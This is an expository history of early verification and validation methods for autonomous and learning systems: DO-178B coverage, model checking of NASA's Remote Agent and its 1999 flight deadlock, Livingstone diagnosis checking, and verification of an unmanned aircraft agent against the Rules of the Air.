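# Verification and validation of autonomous systems and machine-learning components: the early literature of the 2000s and 2010s

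## How safety-critical software was checked, and why autonomy and learning made it harder

Engineers verify and validate a system before they trust it with anything important. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification. Validation checks that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the intended purpose in the real setting. Both practices developed around conventional software, in which a programmer writes out every step and a human operator usually decides when to run it. From the late 1990s, engineers at NASA and elsewhere wanted to use two technologies that the established methods did not suit very well: autonomous systems, which choose their own actions over some period without a human command for each, and neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

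### Passing one check and failing the other

A household thermostat shows the difference between verification and validation. Suppose the specification requires the heater to switch on when the sensor reads below 19°C and off when it reads above 21°C. The programmer codes this correctly, and the program passes every test against the specification. An electrician then mounts the sensor directly above the radiator. The sensor warms up within minutes, the heater switches off, and the far side of the room stays at 15°C. The program passes verification but fails validation, because nobody had written down that the sensor must measure the temperature where people sit. If the programmer had instead typed 22 for 21 and the family liked the warmer room, the program would fail verification but still serve its purpose.

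Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, use the engineers' usual definitions: verification checks that you are building the product right, and validation checks that you are building the right product. Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, defined the terms slightly differently, counting any mechanised evaluation as verification and reserving validation for human review against what people have in mind. By his definition, tools cannot perform validation, and most of the methods below are verification and do not protect against a requirement that nobody thought to write.

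### The conventional process around 2000

Civil aviation had the most fully developed process, set out in DO-178B, which the US standards body RTCA published in 1992. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes it as the main way developers obtained approval for airborne software from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DO-178B was guidance, not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) still presents the DO-178 series as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one. When the FAA recognised the successor, DO-178C, it acknowledged that DO-178B had covered some areas inadequately and contained ambiguities that applicants could misread.

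A safety assessment first assigns each piece of software a level based on the consequences of its failure, from A, where a failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* gives the number as 66 for Level A.

Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, and write code to satisfy those. Every requirement needs test cases, and the project's records link requirements, tests and code so that a reviewer can trace any line of code to the reason it exists. But as Hayhurst and colleagues explain, tests that come from requirements may never run code that does something no requirement mentions. Engineers therefore also measure structural coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests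 have exercised. Unexercised code points to a missing test, an undocumented requirement, or code that should not be there. Any new test must also come from the requirements, since a tester who works from the code will tend to accept whatever it does as correct.

DO-178B uses several grades of coverage. The weakest, statement coverage, applies at Levels A to C and means the tests run every statement at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues show how little this guarantees, using a line of code that divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the whole line. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the same test would still pass.

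Levels A and B add decision coverage, which requires each decision in the program to come out both true and false. For the decision "X or Y", two tests are enough, one with X true and Y false and one with both false. Since Y is false in both, these tests cannot distinguish "X or Y" from "X". Level A therefore adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Adding a third test, with X false and Y true, meets this requirement.

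Testing every combination of inputs would be more thorough still, but a decision with n inputs would then need 2ⁿ tests, whereas MC/DC can need as few as n + 1. John Chilenski, who co-wrote the tutorial, had counted the logical expressions in five Level A airborne units from 1995. Of the 20,256 expressions, about four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. An expression with 36 separate inputs would need about 69 billion tests to cover every combination, but might need only 37 for MC/DC.

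Engineers assess hardware by its failure rate but rely on coverage for software, partly because the two fail differently. Hardware wears out, and a spare part gives real protection. Programs fail almost entirely through design errors, as Pecheur points out, and a backup computer running the same program contains the same error. Coverage shows how thoroughly a program has been checked, but not how reliable it is. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that engineers relied on it partly because nobody had found an objective measure of software quality.

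### Proofs, searches, monitors and arguments

Besides testing, engineers could use model checking. A model checker works on a simplified description of a program, which defines its possible states and the moves allowed between them. It searches all the reachable states for one that breaks a stated property, such as "two processes never hold the same resource", and prints the steps that lead there. The main limit is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as components are added. Ten components with four modes each have about a million joint states, and twenty have about a trillion. Engineers keep the search manageable by leaving detail out of the model, so the search may find no violation only because the model was too simple.

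A theorem prover is a program that helps a person construct a logical proof that a design has some property. The proof can cover infinitely many cases, which a search could never finish checking one by one. But constructing it takes a specialist a great deal of work, and in 2000 Pecheur considered the method limited to small designs for this reason.

Control engineers can prove that a system's error stays bounded or shrinks by finding a Lyapunov function, a non-negative measure of the error that never increases over time. For example, if a controller makes the error e shrink at a rate proportional to its size, so that de/dt = −ke with k positive, then V = e² is a Lyapunov function because dV/dt = −2ke², which is never positive.

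A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a component while it runs and can issue a warning, limit the component or switch it off. A simple example is a cut-out that disconnects the thermostat's heater at 30°C. The cut-out's designer doesn't need to understand the thermostat's program, as long as 30°C is a reliable sign of trouble.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* takes its definition from a 1996 British defence standard, which requires the argument to show that the software satisfies its safety requirements. Test results, proofs and monitors all serve as evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any step from the evidence to the conclusion.

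### Neural networks, fixed and learning

An artificial neural network is a large formula made of many small, similar pieces called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. With the function that Mackall and colleagues describe, the hyperbolic tangent, the output is

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

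which always lies between −1 and 1. With inputs of 0.5 and −1 and weights of 2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.5 and the output about 0.46. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. The nonlinear function is essential, because layers of weighted sums alone would collapse into one weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships. In the commonest kind of training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs for many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. No engineer picks the weights by hand.

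After training, the developers may freeze the weights. The result is a fixed network, which Mackall and colleagues call pre-trained, and it gives the same output for the same input every time. In an online-learning network the weights keep changing while the system is in use. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe a rule that nearly all such learning follows in one form or another:

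new parameters = old parameters + K × learning error

The parameters may be a network's weights. The learning error is typically the gap between what the sensors measured and what the system's internal model predicted, and K, the learning gain, controls how large each correction is. Learning is attractive when, for example, an aircraft's control surface jams. An ordinary controller would keep the settings engineers tuned for the intact aircraft, but a learning controller might find settings that work with the remaining surfaces.

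Neural networks were already in safety-related use by 2001, when Lisboa surveyed them for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. Kurd and Kelly, who cite that survey, name medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas. The networks had only advisory roles in all of these areas, which Kurd and Kelly attribute to the lack of a convincing safety argument for a larger role. Whittaker's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive’s regulated sectors?* describes a May 2025 HSE report on AI in construction, energy, manufacturing and other industries, with maintenance systems among the main uses. The HSE report is based on what companies chose to report about themselves.

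### What autonomy and learning changed

Engineers had mostly tested controllers by scenario. They connected the software to a test harness, fed it a prepared sequence of inputs and compared the outputs with the expected ones. Pecheur explains that this suited conventional spacecraft because operators on the ground triggered each sequence of actions through a command channel, and testers could use the same channel. An autonomous controller takes its own readings and issues its own commands on board, so testers find it much harder to steer it into the situation they want to examine.

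Autonomy also creates far more situations to check. When something odd happened to a conventional spacecraft, experts on the ground worked out a response to that one event. An autonomous program must already contain a response to any combination of events that might occur. Twenty devices that can each be working or broken give about a million combinations, not counting the order in which they break or what the spacecraft was doing at the time. A test suite covers only a tiny portion of these. Pecheur observes that even before autonomy, testing complex software often cost more than developing it.

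Even after passing a test, a system may fail in the same scenario later. An autonomous controller usually has several parts running at once, and small differences in scheduling determine which part acts first, so the same inputs can produce different behaviour on different runs. NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled a spacecraft in 1999, locked up in flight because of a coincidence of timing that had not occurred in a year of testing. Model checking has an advantage here because the checker controls the scheduling in the model and can explore every order of events.

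Neural networks pose a different problem because their behavior depends on their weights, and nobody can pick out one weight and name the requirement it implements. Kurd and Kelly describe networks as scattering their function across the weights in an incomprehensible fashion. Engineers can still trace and test a network's code, which is a short routine of multiplications and additions. Mackall and colleagues recommend doing so, but note that this checks the software and not the training. Structural coverage also helps little, since a single input can run almost every line of the routine.

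That leaves testing on examples held back from training, which yields an overall error rate. Kurd and Kelly did not think this was enough. A network can have a very low average error and still produce a dangerous output in a rare case that the examples missed. They were also unconvinced by techniques that combined several networks to improve accuracy, because engineers still could not work out what function each network computed.

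Unlike a fixed network, a system that learns online may, once in service, no longer be the system that was tested. Jacklin and colleagues note that certification under DO-178B depends on the fielded software behaving as it did in testing. They also report a reply from a researcher named Santhanam, who pointed out that adaptive software is still deterministic, since it behaves the same way given the same inputs and starting conditions. But engineers cannot hold the starting conditions constant, because a pilot may switch on or restart the controller at any moment of a flight. Many learning algorithms adjust their parameters in whichever direction reduces the error most steeply, so they can settle at a nearby minimum of the error when a much better one lies further away. Different starting points can therefore lead to different controllers.

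Jacklin and colleagues saw the main task as showing that learning converges to a repeatable answer, does so quickly enough, and stays stable on the way. In an aircraft, the algorithm may have only a few seconds to converge, but one that learns fast enough to be useful may also swing the controls wildly. Convergence can fail even when the controller is already flying well, because its commands barely change and the algorithm has little to learn from except sensor noise, which tends to pull the learned values towards zero.

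Each proposed remedy had a drawback. Kurd and Kelly considered letting a network learn during development but not in service, which makes the safety argument much easier but prevents the network from adapting to damage in flight. Pecheur suggested that the system might verify each change on board before applying it, though the check would have to run with very little time and memory. Jacklin and colleagues pointed out that designers could often avoid learning by using gain scheduling, in which they calculate several sets of controller settings in advance and the flight computer selects among them by airspeed and altitude. Gain scheduling works when designers can foresee the flight conditions. The best case for a learning controller is therefore in conditions they cannot foresee, but they cannot write tests for those conditions either.

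## A spacecraft that planned for itself: model checking NASA's Remote Agent, 1997 to 2000

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One was the Remote Agent, a program that planned the probe's activities, carried out the plan and responded to failures without waiting for commands from Earth. In May 1999 it became the first artificial intelligence software to control an operational spacecraft. Within a day the program locked up because of the same kind of error that NASA researchers had found in another part of its code two years earlier.

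### The planner, the executive and Livingstone

NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Remote Agent with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Its operators gave it goals instead of the usual timed list of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, lists only two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's position from pictures of asteroids, and run the ion drive for at most 12 hours.

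The planner turned these goals into a schedule of tasks, using a model of the spacecraft made up of rules. One rule required the camera to point at an asteroid while photographing it, so if the probe was facing elsewhere, the planner added a turn. Another specified the ion drive's power needs, which limited what else could run at the same time. Producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's 20 MHz processor.

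The executive received the plan, broke each task into commands and sent them to the flight software one at a time. Livingstone, the diagnosis system, tracked those commands. When the executive switched on the camera, for instance, Livingstone predicted from its model that the switch and current sensors should both show it as on. If they did not, Livingstone searched for the most likely component failures that would explain the readings and recommended a repair, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. If every repair failed, the executive put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan.

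In both the planner and Livingstone, the engineers kept the general reasoning program, called the engine, separate from the model of the spacecraft, so another mission could reuse the engine and would need only a new model. An error could lie in a model, in an engine, or in the way the executive ran many tasks at once, and NASA's researchers used different tools for each.

### Testing around an expected flight

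The usual approach for flight software was to test every path through the program. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, ruled this out because the Remote Agent had to handle an immense number of situations. The team instead took the scenarios it expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days, and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the spacecraft's responses.

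Most of these tests ran on cheap simulators. The testbeds with real flight hardware were in heavy demand and ran no faster than real time, so the team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The simulation ran 35 times faster than real time on ordinary workstations, where the team repeated a batch of 269 planner tests for each of six software releases. All the testbeds gave the Remote Agent the same interface to the spacecraft, so the team expected the results to carry over. That assumption was fair for the logic of a plan but much weaker for timing, which depends on the processor and on whatever else is running.

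Testing found many errors, but accounts differ on how many. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 formal problem reports over two years. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) reports 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may explain part of the gap.

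The planner tests also missed a serious problem. The team had generated the tests so that every pair of parameter values occurred together in at least one of them, but this problem depended on three values: how long the ion drive took to start, how long remained until the next session of asteroid pictures, and how long the probe needed to turn. The tests had also assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour. In such cases the planner worked correctly but ran out of time before it found a plan.

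By then the team had replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one, and it was too late to rebuild the whole test suite. The planner might in principle have had to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days. The engineers worked out by hand the 25 moments at which the structure of a new plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests exposed two new bugs and indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for such a failure.

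From January 1999, a board of senior staff reviewed each proposed bug fix. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, because fixes changed code that had already gone through several rounds of testing, and the time left to retest it was shrinking.

### The 1997 check with SPIN

Separately from this qualification process, researchers at Ames applied model checking to the core of the Remote Agent's executive, which was still in development, in April and May 1997. They wanted to find out whether the technique was practical. They used SPIN, a model checker Gerard Holzmann designed for programs in which several processes run at once.

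The executive ran several tasks concurrently, so it had a large number of possible behaviours. If two tasks have ten steps each, the processor can interleave those steps in 184,756 different orders. SPIN can cover all of these orders by exploring only some of them, because the order of two steps doesn't matter when neither affects the other. This technique is called partial-order reduction.

The researchers focused on how tasks avoided interfering with each other. A task that photographs an asteroid needs the camera to stay on, but another task might try to switch it off. To prevent such conflicts, each task had to record any condition it needed in a shared lock table before bringing that condition about. A background task, the daemon, compared the lock table with a database of the spacecraft's current state. If a locked condition failed, for example because the camera lost power, the daemon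 had to interrupt the tasks that depended on it.

The Lisp code came to about 3,000 lines. The researchers rewrote it by hand as a 500-line model in SPIN's own language, keeping the operations on the lock table, dropping most other details and allowing only a few tasks and conditions. They then stated two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

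They wrote the second property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond "at some later moment".

The attempt to verify the two properties exposed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The first property failed because the programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but had not protected the releasing code itself. If the daemon interrupted a task while it was releasing a lock, the task ended and the lock stayed in place.

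SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds and 7 megabytes of memory. Building the model took far longer. Havelund and colleagues estimated about 12 person-weeks of modelling over six calendar weeks, plus about one week for the verification. Pecheur gives the modelling effort as about 1.5 work-months, roughly half as much, but may have counted calendar time. Pecheur thought the executive's own designers could have built the model with much less trouble, though they would have had to learn SPIN.

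The Remote Agent's programmers considered four of the errors important and doubted that testing would have found them. The errors are good evidence because every one found in the model was also in the Lisp code. Finding no errors would have been weaker evidence, because the researchers had simplified the program informally and acknowledged that the model might omit real errors. Pecheur adds that a property can hold for a system of four components and fail for five, and that for such reasons some people describe model checking as a way to prove systems wrong rather than right.

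### How the executive could miss an event

One of the 1997 errors concerned how the daemon went to sleep. To save processor time, the daemon stopped running when it had nothing to do, and a signal woke it whenever the lock table or the database changed. The signal had no effect if the change occurred while the daemon was still running, so the programmers gave each kind of event a counter. Before going to sleep, the daemon checked whether any counter had changed, and if so, it ran its loop again.

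The processor could switch to another task after the daemon had found the counters unchanged but before it went to sleep. If a condition on the spacecraft failed in that interval, the counter went up and the signal went out, but the daemon missed both because it had finished checking and was not yet asleep. When its turn came again, it went to sleep without detecting the failure. The researchers proposed putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to another task.

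The deadlock in flight had the same cause but involved two tasks that each depended on the other. Suppose task A waits for event 1, which only task B can signal, and B waits for event 2, which only A can signal. Suppose also that A has just signalled event 2, so B is awake, and the counter for event 1 is 7.

1. A compares the counter for event 1 with the value it stored earlier. Both are 7, so A's next step is to sleep.
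2. Before A sleeps, the processor switches to B. B signals event 1, which raises the counter to 8 and would wake any task sleeping on that event, but there is none.
3. B finds no new event 2 and goes to sleep until A signals one.
4. The processor returns to A, which does not check the counter again and goes to sleep until B signals event 1.

Neither task can now wake the other. A critical section around A's check and sleep would have prevented this, because B's signal would have come either before the check, and A would have read the 8, or after A was asleep, and the signal would have woken it. Without the critical section, the program still works nearly every time, because it fails only if B acts in the very short interval between A's check and its sleep.

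### The flight of May 1999

The team had planned to fly the 12-hour scenario first, to build confidence. But Deep Space 1 had an unrelated fault on 6 May, and the recovery and preparations for an asteroid encounter in July left only one week for the experiment. The mission's managers agreed to go straight to the two-day scenario. They had some protection, because a single command could switch off the Remote Agent completely. That command could come from the ground or from the probe's own fault-protection software, which was in effect a runtime monitor.

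The Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers were first surprised when the planner's search took a different route from the one it had taken on the ground. They traced this to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the testbed. The plan was correct, and the next stages went smoothly, including a simulated camera fault that required the planner to produce a new plan.

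At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the controllers noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion drive when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy, and the rest of the program was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The controllers collected what information they could and ended the experiment. The Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives by then. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) report in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* that the spacecraft was 96 million kilometres from Earth at the time.

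By late that afternoon the team had traced the deadlock to a missing critical section in the code that executed plans. The deadlock had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. According to Nayak and colleagues, the race between the two tasks had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing a deadlock. More testing of the same kind might not have helped much, because the testers could not control the scheduling.

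The team wrote a patch the same day and tested it overnight, along with a new six-hour scenario covering the remaining objectives. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch, judging that it had not had enough testing and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The change board had used the same reasoning all spring, since a new scenario exercised code that the team had already tested at length, whereas a patch changed that code. The team also prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the deadlock did recur.

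The six-hour run took place on Friday 21 May. The deadlock did not return, but a message confirming a change in the state of the ion drive never reached the Remote Agent, so its record of the drive's state was wrong. The error did no harm, and the Remote Agent met the rest of its objectives. Bernard and colleagues write that the team had known the program was vulnerable to lost messages but had decided that fixing this was outside the scope of the experiment. Neither of the two properties from 1997 dealt with lost messages.

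Bernard and colleagues also concede that their tests concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and exercised the engines largely as a side effect. They recommend verifying the engines by formal methods. This would be expensive, but engines change little from one mission to the next, so several missions could share the cost.

### Finding the deadlock again in a weekend

The researchers at Ames wanted to know whether model checking could have caught the deadlock before the flight. On Friday 21 May the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without telling them where the error was. The Ames researchers split into two groups and gave themselves until Monday to find it. The first group read through the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The second group received those lines on Saturday, with an explanation of their structure but no hint about the error, and had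 built a small model by Sunday morning. The model checker found a deadlock in the model, the same one that had occurred in flight.

For this they used Java PathFinder, a tool they had started developing after the laborious modelling of 1997. It automatically translated Java programs into SPIN's language. The Remote Agent was written in Lisp, so the second group still had to rewrite the code in Java by hand. This was quick once they understood the Lisp. Havelund and colleagues report that extracting the small program took about two hours, and Pecheur reports that producing two pages of Java took three hours.

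The experiment showed that the tool was useful for confirming a suspected error, but not that it would have found the error if it had had to search the whole executive. The researchers already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. More importantly, members of both groups spotted the likely error by reading the code, because it resembled the daemon error of 1997. Havelund and colleagues say that this helped greatly in narrowing the search. The tool then proved that the error could lock up the program.

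A more thorough check in 1997 could not have prevented the deadlock either, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after that check ended. They had acknowledged the earlier errors but still made the same mistake in new code. Model checking could have caught it only if someone had repeated the check as the program changed, which was hardly practical when each model took weeks to build.

### Making the model small without losing the error

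The event counters could increase without limit, so the program had infinitely many possible states and a complete search would never finish. In the weekend experiment, the researchers made the counter run 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. This kept the search short, but three events in a row would return the counter to its starting value, as if no event had occurred, which could not happen with the real counter. The researchers had no proof that this change preserved every error.

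They later built a tool that made such simplifications by predicate abstraction. The tasks only check whether a counter matches the stored value, so a user can tell the tool to replace both numbers with one true-or-false variable, "the counts are equal". The tool works out how each step of the program affects this variable. If the counts are equal and an event arrives, the variable becomes false. If they are already unequal, the variable alone may not determine whether they match after the next event, so the model checker tries both possibilities.

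Because the search tries both, it covers everything the original program could do and some things it could not. It may therefore raise false alarms, but a property that holds in the simplified program also holds in the original, at least for properties like the absence of deadlock. Choosing which variables to keep is difficult, and Havelund and colleagues note that a poor choice makes the simplified program too rough to check the property at all.

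### Livingstone and the Mars propellant plant

Livingstone's models were much easier to check than the executive, because they were already simplified. Pecheur and Simmons give the example of a valve in *From Livingstone to SMV*. The valve can be open, closed, or in one of two fault states, stuck open or stuck closed. Its flow can be off, low, nominal or high, and must be off when the valve is closed. If a closed valve receives the command to open, its next state is either open or one of the two fault states.

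SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University, takes models in a form very similar to Livingstone's. Pecheur and Simmons wrote a program that translated Livingstone models, along with the properties to check, into SMV's language and converted any error report back into Livingstone's terms. Engineers could then use SMV without learning its language or spending weeks writing a model by hand. When Pecheur and Simmons translated the models from Deep Space 1, they found several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed.

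Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a plant they were designing to make rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. The plant would have to run for months with little human supervision, and Livingstone was to diagnose its faults. The engineers checked, for example, that the plant could reach its normal operating conditions and recover from failures. They could also check for a common modeling mistake, in which two rules apply at once and require a component to be in two different states.

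The plant's model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV could process it in under a minute. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* describes how the model grew from 10¹⁷ states to about 10⁵⁵, which an improved version of SMV could still handle in minutes. SPIN visits states individually, so even at a billion states per second it would take around 10³³ years to cover 10⁵⁰ states.

SMV avoids this by working with sets of states, which it describes by logical conditions. A hundred valves with four possible modes each have about 10⁶⁰ joint states, but the condition "valve 1 is closed" describes a quarter of them. SMV stores such conditions in a compact form called a binary decision diagram and uses the diagram for one set of states to calculate the set of all states that can come next. In the worst case the diagrams grow exponentially, so the method does not suit every system.

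Symbolic model checking suited the plant model because any component could fail at any moment and few events had to happen in a fixed order, so every state lay within three steps of the start. The executive had far fewer states but long sequences in which the order mattered. Comparing the plant model's 10⁵⁰ states with SPIN's 200,000 therefore doesn't show how thorough the two checks were. Most of the larger number comes from combinations of separate faults and commands, in a model that represents a flow only as off, low, nominal or high.

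### From a correct model to a correct diagnosis

A model that passes every check in SMV may still lead Livingstone to the wrong diagnosis, for two reasons given in Pecheur's 2000 report. First, Livingstone takes shortcuts because the general problem is too hard to solve completely, and a shortcut can miss an answer that exists. Second, the sensors may not supply enough information. If a valve is stuck closed, the flow sensor reads "off", but a broken sensor could give the same reading with the valve open. No engine could distinguish these cases without another source of information.

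Checking the engine in SMV was not realistic because its data structures were too large. Lindsey and Pecheur instead built Livingstone PathFinder, which they describe in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*. It runs the real diagnosis engine against a simulated spacecraft. A user specifies a range of commands and faults, and the tool backtracks to try every combination in that range, comparing Livingstone's diagnosis with the fault the simulator introduced. Running the real code removes the doubt about whether a model of the engine matches it, but it is slow, so the range has to be fairly narrow. By default, the simulator and the diagnosis engine use the same model of the spacecraft, so an error in that model could go unnoticed. The researchers applied the tool to a 535-component model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space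 vehicle.

For the sensor problem, Pecheur and two colleagues in Italy had the model checker compare two copies of a spacecraft model that receive the same commands and must produce the same sensor readings. The model checker searches for a case in which one copy has a given fault and the other does not. If it finds one, the designers need another sensor or must accept that the fault can stay hidden. If it finds none, an ideal diagnosis system could identify the fault, but Livingstone still might not. The method handled large models of space vehicles in seconds.

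### Later use on spacecraft

NASA's interest in these tools grew after it lost Mars missions to failures that investigators attributed to software. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, cites those failures in arguing that rovers that navigate long distances on their own will need highly reliable software. Nelson and Pecheur, in *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle*, examined how to use the SMV translator and Livingstone PathFinder within NASA's existing development standards to verify software that would monitor the health of a planned successor to the shuttle. JPL engineers later used SPIN on critical parts of the software for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012. Other researchers have applied model checking to agents that fly unmanned aircraft.

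Some more recent work moves the check onto the spacecraft. Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, model the behaviour of an Earth observation satellite and use the model to develop an onboard verifier, which checks whether a sequence of commands is safe before the satellite executes it. Checking one sequence is a much smaller task than searching every sequence in advance, but it still relies on an accurate model, and the satellite needs a safe alternative when the verifier rejects a sequence.

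## An unmanned aircraft that had to obey the Rules of the Air: checking an agent's decisions

A manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner must show that the aircraft is safe, but not that the pilot will make good decisions, because the regulator assumes that a qualified crew will fly it. An unmanned aircraft may have no human in control for part of a flight, so its manufacturer also needs evidence about the decisions its software makes. British guidance of 2010 required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety standards as manned ones, but regulators had not yet decided what evidence would be enough.

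Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and others at the University of Liverpool proposed checking the software against the Rules of the Air, which pilots in Britain have to follow. They wanted to know whether a program made the decisions a pilot ought to make, whereas the researchers who checked NASA's Remote Agent had looked for errors in how its tasks shared resources.

### Decisions in one layer, control in another

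*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an autonomous aircraft built in layers. The bottom layer is the hardware. Above it, a control layer such as an autopilot holds the aircraft on a heading or flies it to a given point. The top layer is an agent, a program that makes the main choices: where to go, when to ask for permission to taxi, and what to do about another aircraft. Once it has chosen, it leaves the flying to the autopilot until something new happens.

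This division makes model checking practical. The autopilot works with speeds and angles that can take any value within a range, but the agent usually receives yes-or-no reports, such as whether a reading has passed a threshold, so the model checker has far fewer states to search.

The group built the agent from beliefs, desires and intentions, terms it uses as metaphors. The agent's beliefs are the information, possibly wrong, that it stores about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently acting on. This design gives every choice an explicit reason in the program, which a logical formula can refer to. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that a neural network can also act autonomously, but the reasons for its actions are often opaque.

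A programmer using the group's language, Gwendolen, gives the agent a set of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. One plan is triggered when the agent must choose between avoiding an approaching aircraft and changing heading for navigation. If the agent believes it is in normal flight, it adopts the goal of avoiding the aircraft.

To check the plans, the group built AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder, which by then could run Java programs directly instead of translating them for SPIN. AJPF runs the agent program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model of it. Whenever the agent might receive a report from a sensor, the tool follows one branch in which the report arrives and another in which it does not, so the group did not need a theory of how the world behaves. A property that passes the check holds for every sequence of reports the tool can supply, including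 sequences that could never occur in a real flight.

### Three rules, checked with two tools

In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried this on three rules:

- **Head-on rule:** when two aircraft approach each other head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- **Left-turn rule:** an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
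- **Taxi rule:** an aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

They chose the first two rules partly because these can conflict. The full regulations run to about 15,000 words, and many of the other rules were unsuitable for a first attempt. Some specify heights and distances, which the model did not include, and others depend on vague ideas such as what another pilot intends.

The group first wrote a simple version of the aircraft's software for SPIN, with advice from the manufacturer BAE Systems. One process, the Executive, made the decisions. Other processes represented the sensors, the navigation system and air traffic control, and sent the Executive messages at arbitrary moments. To resolve the conflict between the rules, the group made the formula for the left-turn rule apply only when no object was approaching. All three rules held, and SPIN checked each one in milliseconds.

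They then rewrote the Executive in Gwendolen, with 44 plans, and restated the rules in terms of its beliefs. The head-on rule became:

□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) → B(exec, direction(right)))

The formula means that whenever the Executive believes an object is approaching, it also believes it is turning right. The box again means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". B(exec, …) means that the Executive, the agent called exec, believes what follows. "objectIsApproaching" records a report of an aircraft ahead, and "direction(right)" records that the Executive has set a course to the right.

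Both halves of the formula refer to beliefs stored in the agent's memory. The plan for avoiding an aircraft adds "direction(right)" before "objectIsApproaching". In the opposite order, the memory could have briefly contained "objectIsApproaching" without "direction(right)", and the rule would then have failed even though the aircraft turned just as promptly.

The Gwendolen agent also satisfied all three rules, but each check now took minutes or hours. To test whether AJPF would catch a realistic mistake, the group changed the agent so that avoidance no longer took priority over navigation. The agent would then start turning right to avoid an aircraft and immediately turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when the group checked the head-on rule.

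A sensible pilot sometimes breaks that rule. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a turn to the right would take both aircraft to the same side. The group added plans that took the other aircraft's apparent intention into account. Since the new agent would sometimes turn left, they had to replace the original formula with separate formulas for when the other aircraft intends to turn right, when it intends to turn left, and when its intention is unknown. The new agent satisfied all of these formulas.

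Webster and colleagues argue that this does not really conflict with the Rules of the Air, because pilots have to interpret the rules and sometimes depart from them to stay safe. They may well be right, but a model checker cannot confirm it. The group had changed the specification to fit the behaviour it wanted, and judging whether the new specification is right is a matter of validation.

### A verified agent that flies into another aircraft

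Suppose an unmanned aircraft and a light aircraft are flying straight towards each other at 100 knots each. The unmanned aircraft's sensor should detect the light aircraft at 20,000 feet, about 59 seconds before they meet, but it detects nothing.

1. The Executive asks the sensor for news and receives no report, so it never adds the belief "objectIsApproaching".
2. The head-on rule requires a right turn only when the Executive has that belief. The rule therefore holds, and the Executive keeps to its course.
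3. The same happens each time the Executive asks, until the two aircraft collide.

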